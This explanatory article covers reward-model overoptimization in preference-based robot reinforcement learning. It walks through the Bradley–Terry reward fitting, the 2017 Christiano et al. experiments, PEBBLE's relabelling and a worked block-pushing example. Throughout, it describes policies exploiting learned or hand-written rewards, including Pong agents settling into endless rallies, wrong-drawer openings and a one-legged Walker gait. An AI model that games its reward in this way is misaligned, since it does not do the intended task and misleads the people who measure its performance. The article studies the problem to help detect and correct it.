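# Overoptimization of preference-learned rewards in online robot reinforcement learning

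## How a robot learns a reward from comparisons and comes to exploit it

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot from human comparisons of its behaviour instead of a hand-written formula for the task. A person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network called the reward model learns from these choices to score behaviour, and a training algorithm then changes the robot's behaviour to raise the score. The method suits tasks that people cannot easily specify but can recognise when done well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples, and later methods for robots build on its procedure.

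A reward model is only an estimate, though. It is learned from hundreds or thousands of human choices between behaviours the robot has already tried, but training moves the robot toward new ones. When the model scores a behaviour too highly, training pushes the robot toward it. Researchers call the result overoptimization. One proposed remedy is to keep showing the person new behaviour throughout training and use their choices to correct the reward model.

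### Some reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the robot is in a state (the angles and velocities of its joints, say) and takes an action (a set of motor commands). The policy is the learned rule for choosing an action in each state. In the textbook setting the environment responds to every action with a reward, which is a single number, and the return is the total reward over an episode, meaning one run of the task. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial for newcomers, gives the common discounted form of the return:

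$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The aim of training is a policy with the highest expected return.

An action may pay off only much later, so many algorithms also train a Q-function, a network that estimates the total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Its values should satisfy the Bellman equation:

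$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action the policy takes there. An action is worth the reward it earns now plus the value of whatever comes next. Training moves the estimate on the left toward the quantity on the right, which itself contains an estimate, so an error in one Q-value can spread to others.

On-policy algorithms learn from data the current policy has just collected, then discard it. Off-policy algorithms can learn about one policy from data that another policy collected. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) explains the standard example, Q-learning, which learns about the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, while a different policy that sometimes acts at random gathers the experience. Off-policy training usually draws on a replay buffer,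 a store of past experience. *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the buffer as holding a mixture of data from earlier policies.

Reusing old experience saves a lot of robot time, but when the reward is learned, each stored step carries a reward from an earlier version of the reward model, which becomes outdated as the model changes. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms because these cope better with a changing reward. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the buffer of old experience and recomputed all its rewards after every update of the reward model, a step called relabelling.

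### The training loop

In preference-based learning the environment supplies no reward at all. The reward model takes its place, and training goes round the following loop.

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces new experience.
2. The system cuts this experience into segments, usually one or two seconds long, and selects pairs of them. Each pair is a query. Selection can be random, or it can favour pairs with high ensemble disagreement, the variance among the predictions of several reward models trained on the same labels.
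3. A teacher watches both segments and labels the query: the left one is better, the right one is better, or they are equally good. If the teacher cannot compare them, the system drops the pair.
4. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the learned return, the total of the reward model's outputs over an episode.
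6. The improved policy acts again, and its behaviour supplies the next queries.

In the 2017 work, these processes ran at the same time. The first queries compared clips from an untrained policy. The query rate then fell during training, dropping by about half when the number of elapsed time steps doubled. Christiano and colleagues wanted a decent reward model early, but they also wanted to save some labels for states the robot would reach later. Their contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and feedback covered less than 1% of the robot's interaction with its environment, so the policy relied on the reward model to generalise to the rest.

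### From choices to scores

A label says which segment is better without saying by how much. To get numbers out of such answers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise preferences. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ is

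$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. It gives 50% when the sums are equal, about 73% for a lead of 1, and about 88% for a lead of 2. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with a gap in points corresponding to a chance of winning.

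Fitting the model means adjusting the network so that the teacher's actual answers become probable. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \Big( y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i) \log (1-p_i) \Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first segment of pair $i$, and $y_i$ records the answer: 1 for the first segment, 0 for the second, or 0.5 for a tie. If the model gave 88% to the segment the teacher chose, that label adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it gave 88% to the other segment, the label adds about 2.13, and the network's weights move accordingly.

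People sometimes pick the worse clip even when the better one is obvious, but the plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability when the predicted gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and limits how much one careless answer can change the scores.

### What comparisons leave open

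Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so preference labels cannot reveal the change. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues normalised the reward model's output to zero mean and constant standard deviation before training the policy on it. The offset is harmless if all episodes have the same length. But if an episode can end early, a positive offset encourages the robot to prolong it, and a negative one encourages the robot to end it sooner.

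The scale of the rewards is also hard to recover, because multiplying them all by ten doesn't change which segment is better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that error-free comparisons cannot determine the scale, even with infinite data. Noisy comparisons can reveal it if the teacher errs exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, because the error rate on a pair then shows how far apart the two segments' rewards are. In practice, no teacher follows the formula exactly, and nobody can repeat each comparison endlessly. The unknown scale is mostly a nuisance in tuning, since the best policy stays the same under any positive scaling.

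States that appear in no labelled segment are a more serious problem because the loss has no term for them. Two reward models can agree on every labelled segment, differ wildly everywhere else and still get the same loss. Outside the labelled segments, a model extrapolates in a way that depends on its architecture and starting weights. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that if a learned reward is carried into a new environment where the reachable states are very different, it mostly reflects the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some fits over others.

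A similar shift happens within a single environment as the policy improves. Its visitation distribution (how often it reaches each state and action) drifts away from the one on which the labels were collected.

### Overoptimization, and a block pushed too far

The true reward is the score that expresses what the teacher wants, and the true return is its total over an episode. Overoptimization occurs when training raises the learned return while the true return stalls or falls. When this happens, the policy is exploiting the reward model.

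In a hypothetical example, a robot pushes a block along a table, and the teacher wants the block to travel one metre. If it travels $x$ metres, the true reward is $1 - |1 - x|$, which rises from 0 at the start to 1 at one metre and falls back to 0 at two. Each push is a whole episode and a whole segment, so reward and return are the same.

At first the robot pushes weakly, so the first comparisons cover distances from 0 to 0.8 metres. Within that range a longer push is always better, so the learned reward $r(x) = x$ ranks every pair correctly, including pairs that were not labelled. Training then begins, and the policy can choose any distance up to two metres.

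| Distance pushed (m) | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The policy ends up pushing two metres, where the learned reward is 2 and the true reward is 0. The labels stop at 0.8 metres, and beyond that the reward model extrapolates. Up to one metre the extrapolation is correct and useful, because a robot confined to the labelled range would have stopped short of the best push. Past one metre, the same extrapolation rewards the robot for pushing too far.

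The teacher now compares two pushes from the new behaviour, one of 1.8 metres and one of 2.0. Their true rewards are 0.2 and 0, so the teacher prefers the shorter push, a choice to which $r(x) = x$ gave a probability of only 45%. If the reward model has a separate slope $b$ beyond one metre, so that $r(x) = 1 + b(x-1)$ there, with $b = 1$ at the start, the loss on the new label is $\ln(1 + e^{0.2b})$. This loss falls as $b$ falls, so fitting pushes $b$ below zero. The learned reward then peaks at one metre, and a policy trained on it returns to pushes of about that length.

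Placing the bend at exactly one metre made the correction look too easy. A real network learns only from the labels, which imply that the reward rises below 0.8 metres and falls near 2, so it may put the peak anywhere in between. If the peak lands at 1.4 metres, the next policy pushes that far and earns a true reward of 0.6. The teacher then compares pushes around that distance and prefers the shorter ones, which moves the peak to a shorter distance. The correction can therefore take several rounds of running the policy and asking the teacher for comparisons.

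Comparing long pushes only with each other corrects the slope of the learned reward in that region but not its height. A reward model that gives 1.8 to the 1.8-metre push and 1.6 to the 2-metre push ranks the new pair correctly, yet it still scores both above the ideal push. Comparing a short push with a long one, such as 0.8 metres against 2 metres, helps correct the height. The teacher prefers the 0.8-metre push, whereas $r(x) = x$ gave a 77% probability that the 2-metre push would be preferred. Fitting the teacher's label lowers the learned reward for long pushes.

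Accuracy on held-out labels does not reveal any of this. Robots that plan by searching against a learned reward have the same problem. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found that harder search cut the true return by up to 76% while held-out accuracy stayed between 0.75 and 0.97.

Monitoring the true return can also miss exploitation, because task success can rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a frozen (no longer updated) reward that scores camera images against a written instruction. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward was instead the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6,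 which was within the margin of error. On a physical arm, the policies trained on the visual reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before that training.

The reward model scored most failed attempts low because they achieve little, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but it outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, little better than chance. If true return means task success, it rose throughout, so this case would not count as overoptimization under the definition above.

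### Where the errors come from

A high score for bad behaviour can have three separate causes, and more comparisons do not help equally with all of them.

In the block example, the cause is missing labels, since nobody had compared long pushes and the reward model had to extrapolate. The case for further queries is strongest here, provided they cover the states the policy now visits.

Labels can also be wrong. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, used a program as the teacher and flipped one in ten of its answers. The algorithms tested, including PEBBLE, did well when all the labels were correct but often did poorly when some were wrong. A clip can also leave out something the reward depends on. The standard simulated robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints, which a person cannot see in a video. Christiano and colleagues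 removed those penalties from their tasks. Had they kept them, even a very large number of careful human labels would have carried almost no information about that part of the reward.

The Bradley–Terry formula above assumes that people choose between clips by adding up the reward in each, but they may be doing something else, such as judging how far each action falls short of the best one available. This shortfall is known as regret. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people to judge by regret. Rewards learned from their answers with a regret-based formula led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from an untrained group. Teaching people to add up reward worked comparatively badly.

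Inflated value estimates are a fault of the Q-function, and they can arise even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose ten possible actions are all worth exactly 0.5, and the network's estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will probably pick one the network overrates, because the largest of ten such estimates averages about 0.65. The Bellman equation carries that surplus into the estimate for the previous step, where the same selection happens again. In the extreme case where every step adds 0.15, a discount factor of 0.99 lets the inflation build up to about 15.

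Value overestimation was a problem before most work on learned rewards for robots. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) traces it to noise in the value estimates and proposes, among other things, delaying policy updates until the estimates have settled. A learned reward worsens the problem because its errors enter every Q-value. To limit this, *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from a fixed dataset, lowers the discount factor where the value estimates vary most, so that uncertain future rewards count for less.

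In simulation, researchers can distinguish a reward error from a value error by running the policy and adding up the reward model's outputs. If the Q-function predicted far more than that total, the value estimates are inflated, and new labels will not directly fix them. If the prediction was about right but the true return is much lower, the reward model is wrong.

### Scripted teachers

That test needs the true return, and with a human teacher nobody has it. A person's wishes do not come as a function that a computer can evaluate on every step of every episode. Researchers get round this by taking a simulated task that already has a reward function, hiding the function from the robot, and writing a short script that reads it to answer the queries. The error-free version in B-Pref prefers whichever segment has the larger total:

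$$\text{prefer } \sigma^0 \quad \text{if} \quad \sum_t r(s^0_t,a^0_t) > \sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t), \quad \text{otherwise prefer } \sigma^1$$

The same function $r$ that produced the labels can also evaluate the policy. Researchers can plot learned return and true return during training and see where the two diverge. They can also divide the true return by what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with direct access to $r$, as Lee and colleagues do in B-Pref. A ratio of 1 means that learning from comparisons worked as well as learning from $r$ itself. And because the script produces labels instantly, researchers can repeat an experiment ten times, which would take human teachers days.

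However, a perfect script is an unusually good teacher. B-Pref separately tests some of the human behaviors it leaves out: random variation in close cases, mistakes, extra weight on the end of a clip, ties, and refusals to judge when neither segment shows anything useful. On a walking task with a four-legged robot, a script that declared ties or skipped poor pairs led to better policies than one that always picked a winner. Scripts remain common in 2026, sometimes with errors added to make them more realistic. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, added noise that altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

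People can differ from a scripted teacher in a more serious way than making random errors, because they can deliberately disagree with the benchmark's reward. In a study with five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most labellers in some comparisons preferred the segment with the lower true return, meaning its return under the benchmark's reward. They found the higher-scoring segment clumsy or roundabout, even though the interface displayed the returns above the clips. A scripted teacher would have marked those answers as mistakes, and a policy trained on them would have lost true return for doing what people liked.

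Labels from a single script also all reflect the same preference. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only scripted labels, and the researchers suspect that their crowd-sourced labels mix several preferences that one reward model may not capture well.

The difference between human and scripted labels varies by task. In the 2017 experiments, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones on most of the simulated robots. On one four-legged robot they did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with people across its robot tasks, though on one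 walking task the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Those policies learned from fixed datasets and gathered no new experience under the learned reward, so the small average gap is weak evidence about robots that learn online.

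## What happened when the queries stopped early: the 2017 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested whether a teacher has to keep answering queries. They compared policies trained with queries throughout to policies whose reward model had learned only from queries gathered at the beginning. This was one of several ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to find out how much it matters. The policies with only early labels did poorly, and on the video game Pong some learned to keep the ball in play without scoring.

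### The robots, the games and the labels

The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In most of them, a simple body has to move to the right: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer, a cheetah or a four-legged "ant". The others involve reaching for a target with an arm or balancing one or two poles. Christiano and colleagues also used seven Atari games. They trained all the policies with policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy directly so that actions followed by higher returns become more likely.

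The researchers designed the 2017 experiment so that the policy could learn about the task only through the teacher. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals something about the goal even if the reward is hidden. They replaced these early endings with a penalty in the true reward, and the reward model had to learn this penalty from comparisons. In the games, they blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score.

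For the main robot results a person answered 700 queries per task. The ablations used an error-free scripted teacher instead.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient algorithm | TRPO | A2C |
| Segment length | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Scripted labels in the ablations | 700 | 5,500 |
| Share collected before training, in the usual method | 25% (175 labels) | 9% (500 labels) |
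| Relative label rate after $T$ million frames | $2/(T+2)$ | about $5/(T+5)$ |
| Runs averaged | 5 | 3 |

The usual method trained three reward models and averaged their outputs. To choose queries, it sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. The conference version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues adds that these pairs came from the policy's latest experience. So on the robots, both versions of the training began with clips of an untrained policy, but the usual method reserved 525 of its 700 labels for clips of what the robot did afterwards.

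### A falling label rate

Those later labels became less frequent as training went on. Under the formula for the robots, the label rate falls to half its starting value after 2 million frames, a quarter after 6 million and a tenth after 18 million. On the games, about half of the 5,000 later labels would come in the first 12 million frames of a 50-million-frame run. Christiano and colleagues called this compromise between early accuracy and later coverage "label annealing".

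They took two further precautions on the games. They fitted the reward model to the first 500 labels for 200 passes before training any policy, because a policy trained on an unfitted model might learn something bad and never recover. They also kept only the latest 3,000 labels for fitting, so that old labels would not outnumber new ones, which might describe quite different behaviour.

Contractors did not keep closely to the labelling schedule, and when one of them departed from the usual timing on the hopper, the robot's progress became irregular. On most of the games, runs with human labels did about as well as runs with scripted labels or slightly worse, and they often matched runs with 40% fewer scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human error, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling rates may have contributed to the weaker results, since a burst of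 labelling can concentrate the answers on a narrow range of states.

The query rate does not have to fall during training, at least for Pong. An independent reproduction of the method, *learning from human preferences*, trained an agent to play Pong from scripted labels that arrived at a constant rate. It used a single reward model and chose its queries at random. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) still queries more often at first, partly to reduce the influence of the reward model's random starting weights. The longer gaps later in training give the policy time to adapt to each new reward model, so the next queries show more informative behaviour.

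### Early labels alone

Christiano and colleagues describe the performance of policies trained on early labels as poor, but their text gives no figure for the loss on any robot or game and doesn't describe anything a robot did wrong as a result. They published the comparison as plots of performance during training, one for each task. The early-label policies fell short of the usual method, which used 700 labels spread through training and nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, although its training was less stable.

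The reported failure occurred in Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth and score when the other misses. With scripted labels throughout training, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. With early labels only, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events over and over.

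Christiano and colleagues attribute this to a change in the distribution of states the policy visits. The early labels cover the states an untrained policy reaches, and they write that "the predictor captures only part of the true reward". A policy that maximises this part can behave in ways the full reward would not favour. The conference version reports the long volleys but omits this explanation.

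The 2017 paper does not trace the volleys to particular labels, but the rules of Pong offer a possible explanation. An untrained player misses most balls, so its clips contain many lost points and few won ones. Suppose the reward model learns to give −1 for a lost point and nothing for a won one. An agent that wins 12 points and loses 8 then has a learned return of −8 and a true return of +4, while an agent that rallies forever has a return of 0 on both measures. Training on the learned reward would favour the endless rally, because winning a point earns nothing and the next serve is another chance to lose.

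An observation in *learning from human preferences* supports the same conclusion. In its Pong runs, the reward model seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball. That agent kept receiving labels and learned the game. But if a reward model had learned little about scoring, even a small bonus for each hit would make a long rally even more attractive.

Resuming the queries after the agent had settled into such rallies might not have helped much. A scripted teacher rates two clips as equal if nobody scores in either, and an agent that never scores produces no clips of won points. Queries are useful while the agent still wins points occasionally, which is a reason to keep asking them during training rather than wait until the behaviour has visibly gone wrong.

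The reward model for the robot that pushed its block too far gave high scores to bad behaviour. The Pong agent's reward model may instead have scored the rallies about right but scored better play too low. The agent's true return probably rose as it stopped losing points, and then stalled. Overoptimization requires that the learned return was still rising at that stage, but the text gives no learned returns, so it is unknown whether this happened.

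The simulated hopper's backflip is a clearer example of how early clips could leave out part of a task, although Christiano and colleagues did not run the ablation on it. They taught the hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 queries that took them less than an hour. An untrained hopper is very unlikely to do a backflip by accident. If every query had come from its first movements, the teacher could have rewarded a promising movement but would almost never have seen a landing to judge.

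### What else changed with the timing

Moving all the queries to the start changes which states they cover, and it may also make the labels less informative. B-Pref points out that a random policy reaches few kinds of states and does nothing coherent, so its queries resemble one another and the answers carry little information. By that argument, 700 early labels are less useful than 700 labels spread over training, even before the policy moves away from the states they cover. A run that showed the teacher a wide variety of competent and incompetent behaviour before training would have helped to separate this effect from the policy's later move to unlabelled states. If that run had done well, the trouble would have been poor coverage, which a good initial dataset can fix without further queries.

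The early-label reward was also frozen, which should have made training easier in one respect, since a policy learns more readily from a reward that stays the same. Christiano and colleagues had to adjust TRPO's incentive to explore because the algorithm may explore too little when the reward keeps changing. Continued querying still did better. But a changing reward also gives the policy less time to exploit any one mistake. Later labels could therefore have helped by correcting the reward's errors, or partly by changing which errors it had before the policy could fully exploit them.

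Measuring the reward model's error in the states each policy visited would have helped to settle this, and the true reward was available for comparison because the teacher was scripted. A reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. They reported how well the policies performed, which is only indirect evidence about the reward model. With 1,400 labels on the robot tasks, policies trained on the learned reward did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be because the learned reward gave earlier credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. So a reward model can differ from the true reward and still train a good policy, and a poor return alone does not show where the model was wrong.

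The size of the effect also depends on the reward model. The true rewards in the robot tasks are all polynomials of at most second degree in quantities such as position and velocity. A model restricted to such formulas would have had far fewer ways to misjudge behavior outside the labelled clips. Christiano and colleagues used a general neural network so that the method would also work on tasks with more complicated rewards, and they acknowledged that a simpler approach was possible for these tasks.

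The games have a smaller discrepancy, in the number of labels. The run called "pretraining", apparently the one with early labels only, had 5,000 labels, while the others had 5,500. This 9% shortfall is unlikely to explain why an agent never tries to score, but it slightly favours continued querying in the comparison.

### Does feedback always have to continue?

Christiano and colleagues conclude that, in general, human feedback needs to be interleaved with reinforcement learning. Their experiment is good evidence for the narrower claim that labels on an untrained policy's behavior are often not enough. It compares queries throughout training with queries only at the very beginning, so it cannot show whether stopping halfway would have done any harm. Under their own schedule, most of the labels had arrived long before the end of training, which suggests that a few late ones may be enough,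 but they did not test this.

Results from language models suggest that the need for new labels during training depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared a reward model trained once, on labels collected in advance, with one that received new labels during training and was refitted 19 more times. The new labels mattered for summarising text but not for simpler changes of style. As in the robot experiments, they were collected because training moves the policy away from the behaviour already labelled. A language model can already write when this training begins, whereas a robot in the 2017 experiments started with random movements, so its first clips showed almost nothing of what it eventually did well.

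## PEBBLE: querying throughout training while reusing old experience

The 2017 experiments supported spreading queries over training, but their on-policy algorithms could not reuse old experience. Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE queries the teacher for comparisons throughout training and also reuses old experience. It explores for a period before the first query, spaces query sessions through training, and relabels the whole replay buffer whenever the reward model changes.

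### Exploration before the first label

Clips of an untrained robot tell the reward model little, so PEBBLE begins by training the policy to reach as many different states as it can, without a teacher. The quantity it tries to raise is the entropy of the visited states,

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(s)\right]$$

where $p(s)$ is the density of visits around state $s$. Entropy is low when the robot keeps returning to a few states and high when its visits are spread thinly over many.

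For a robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities, $p(s)$ is hard to estimate directly, so PEBBLE uses the distance between states instead. For each state $s_t$ it finds the $k$-th nearest of the other states in its experience, $s_t^k$, and gives the policy the bonus

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

If many visited states are close to $s_t$, its $k$-th neighbour is close and the bonus is low. A state whose $k$-th neighbour is 0.1 away gets a bonus of −2.3, while one whose $k$-th neighbour is 2 away gets 0.7. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the density around $s_t$ is roughly inversely proportional to the distance to its $k$-th neighbour raised to the power $d$. So $-\log p(s_t)$ is about $d$ times the bonus plus a constant, and raising the average bonus raises the entropy.

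In the B-Pref implementation of PEBBLE, this exploration phase lasts 10,000 steps. It would have helped the robot that pushed its block too far, because a policy rewarded for novelty would have tried two-metre pushes early on, and the teacher could have ranked them low before any policy was trained to produce them. On a harder task such as walking, 10,000 steps of exploration produce varied movement but hardly a competent gait, so the teacher still has to see what the robot does later in training.

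### Sessions of queries

After exploration, PEBBLE follows the usual training loop, with its queries drawn from stored experience and grouped into sessions.

Lee and colleagues asked 140 queries every 20,000 steps on the Walker and Cheetah tasks (a simulated two-legged robot and a simulated running robot), and 70 on the four-legged Quadruped. A budget of 1,400 queries therefore ran out after roughly 200,000 to 400,000 steps. The policy then kept training with a frozen reward, so "throughout training" describes these runs only loosely. On the robot-arm tasks in B-Pref, they used up to 20,000 queries, asking 100 every 5,000 steps, and the queries lasted for a million steps.

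PEBBLE uses three reward models, each a small network with a tanh output that keeps the reward for any step between −1 and 1. This limits the effect of a single error. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted learned return cannot exceed 100, but a bad behaviour can still score as well as a perfect one.

The policy learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random as well as for earning a high return. SAC trains a Q-function by reducing the squared error

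$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(s,a) - \hat r - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\right], \qquad V(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[\bar Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\right]$$

on steps drawn from the replay buffer. Here $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the Q-function, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth. SAC then shifts the policy toward actions with high Q-values. The reward $\hat r$ in this formula is the number stored in the buffer, which may be out of date.

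### Why stale rewards do damage

Suppose the block-pushing robot's buffer holds 80 two-metre pushes, each stored with the faulty model's reward of 2. The teacher then compares some long pushes, and the refitted model correctly assigns a reward of 0 to a two-metre push and 1 to a one-metre push. The robot makes 20 more two-metre pushes, each stored with a reward of 0.

Each push is a whole episode, so fitting the Q-function by squared error pulls its value for a two-metre push toward the average stored reward. That average is $(80 \times 2 + 20 \times 0)/100 = 1.6$, still well above the ideal push's value of 1, so the policy keeps overshooting even though the reward model no longer rewards it. The average does not fall below 1 until the robot has made more than 80 two-metre pushes under the new reward model.

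Relabelling changes all 80 old entries to 0 at once. The Q-function still needs some training to catch up, since changing the buffer does not change the network's weights. But the robot can learn from the corrected rewards without repeating its mistake. The benefit is larger in longer tasks, because the Bellman equation passes a stale reward back into the values of all the steps that lead to it. Relabelling also removes the novelty bonuses left over from exploration.

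*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines teams of agents that receive an extra reward whose weights change during training. The extra reward was only about 5% of the size of the main one, but training still failed. The buffer held 5,000 episodes, so each training batch could mix rewards from thousands of versions of the weights. The paper attributes the failure to the inconsistency of these stored rewards, along with other effects of a changing reward. No formal bound yet relates the error in the Q-function's training targets to the age of the buffer and the drift of the reward.

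In a Walker test closer to PEBBLE's setting, *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts the robot with poor experience, all labeled with zero reward. Performance was worse when these rewards stayed at zero than when they followed the reward model. The teacher gave numerical ratings rather than comparisons, but the stored rewards become outdated in the same way.

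Relabeling predates PEBBLE. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also credits the technique to Ibarz and colleagues, who used it in 2018 for Atari games.

### What relabelling spreads

Keeping old rewards slows the effect of new errors as well as corrections. Suppose the buffer holds 200 pushes of 0.3 metres, correctly stored with a reward of 0.3, and a refitted model wrongly gives such pushes 1.5. Without relabelling, one new push stored at 1.5 raises the average to about 0.31, and the policy barely changes. With relabelling, all 200 rewards become 1.5 immediately, and the Q-function learns from 200 consistent examples that a weak push is better than the ideal one, before the robot makes another push.

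The next session can undo this just as quickly if one of its queries exposes the error. Relabelling therefore makes the policy depend heavily on the latest reward model, which helps only if later models are better than earlier ones. That is likely while informative labels keep arriving. Once the query budget runs out, the reward model stops changing, and any mistake in it stays in the reward labels of every stored step it affects.

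Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that a wrong reward in interactive learning also affects the data for the next reward model, because it changes the policy and so the behaviour available for queries. This can help correct the error, since a policy that exploits it produces clips of the exploit for the teacher to reject. But the policy may also stop producing the behaviour needed for a useful comparison, as may have happened with the endless rallies in Pong.

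### Results with a scripted teacher

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a standard set of simulated robots, and on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-world. A scripted teacher answered the queries, and they averaged the results over ten runs. The baseline was PrefPPO, a version of the 2017 method that uses PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm.

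On the locomotion tasks, PEBBLE received between 400 and 1,400 queries, and PrefPPO between 1,400 and 2,100. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE reached the same true return as SAC trained on the true reward. PrefPPO had at least as many labels but did not match PPO trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also did better on the robot arm tasks, but it needed more queries. Learning to open a window took 2,500, which would take a person two to three and a half hours to answer at the pace of the 2017 contractors.

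Some of this advantage could have come from exploration or better-chosen queries. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO both as well, and PEBBLE still did better in most environments, by a wide margin on the robot arms. The main remaining difference between the two is PEBBLE's off-policy algorithm with its relabelled buffer.

In an ablation on Quadruped-walk with 1,400 queries, relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase made learning faster and raised the final return further. Lee and colleagues plausibly attribute the gain from exploration to the more varied behaviour shown to the teacher. But exploration also gives SAC a fuller buffer and a policy that already moves around, and the ablation does not separate those benefits from the effect of better labels.

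The gain from exploration fits the suggestion that early labels did badly in 2017 partly because the clips were so similar. The schedule of later queries seems to matter less. With the total number of queries fixed, B-Pref compared sessions of equal size with sessions that started twice as large and shrank, and with sessions that started half as large and grew. Neither alternative brought a big gain in most environments. None of the schedules put all the queries at the start, so the comparison doesn't contradict the 2017 result.

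### Did PEBBLE's policies exploit the learned reward?

True returns are only indirect evidence on this question, but in B-Pref, Lee and colleagues also compared the learned and true rewards directly. They ran policies trained by PEBBLE on four tasks (Walker, Quadruped, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole), plotted both rewards at each step, and described the two as "reasonably well-aligned". If the policies had badly exploited the reward model, the learned rewards would have been high where the true rewards were low, so the plots are evidence against severe exploitation in those runs.

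This evidence is still fairly weak. Lee and colleagues judged the match by eye, and the teacher made no errors. The tanh function also puts the learned reward on a different scale, so the plots can show whether the two rewards rise and fall together but not whether the learned reward is too high overall. The block example had the same problem when the teacher compared only long pushes.

PEBBLE's best-known claim about exploitation concerns the benchmark's reward for Walker-walk rather than a learned one. That reward depends on the torso's height and uprightness and on forward speed, and has no term for how the robot uses its legs. Lee and colleagues found that SAC, trained on this reward, learned to walk on one leg while scoring about the maximum of 1,000. When they instead trained a Walker from 200 human comparisons, it walked on both legs, though Abbeel, a PEBBLE co-author, gives the figure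 in his slides as 150 queries in under 20 minutes.

The demonstration supports the claim as Lee and colleagues intended it. A person could see that the one-legged gait was wrong and correct it in a few minutes, without working out which formula would rule it out. This shows that human labels avoided an error in a hand-written reward, but it doesn't measure whether the policy exploited the reward model learned from those labels. Measuring that would have been hard without a true reward for comparison. A partial test would have been to stop the queries, train for much longer on the frozen reward and ask people whether the gait was still improving.

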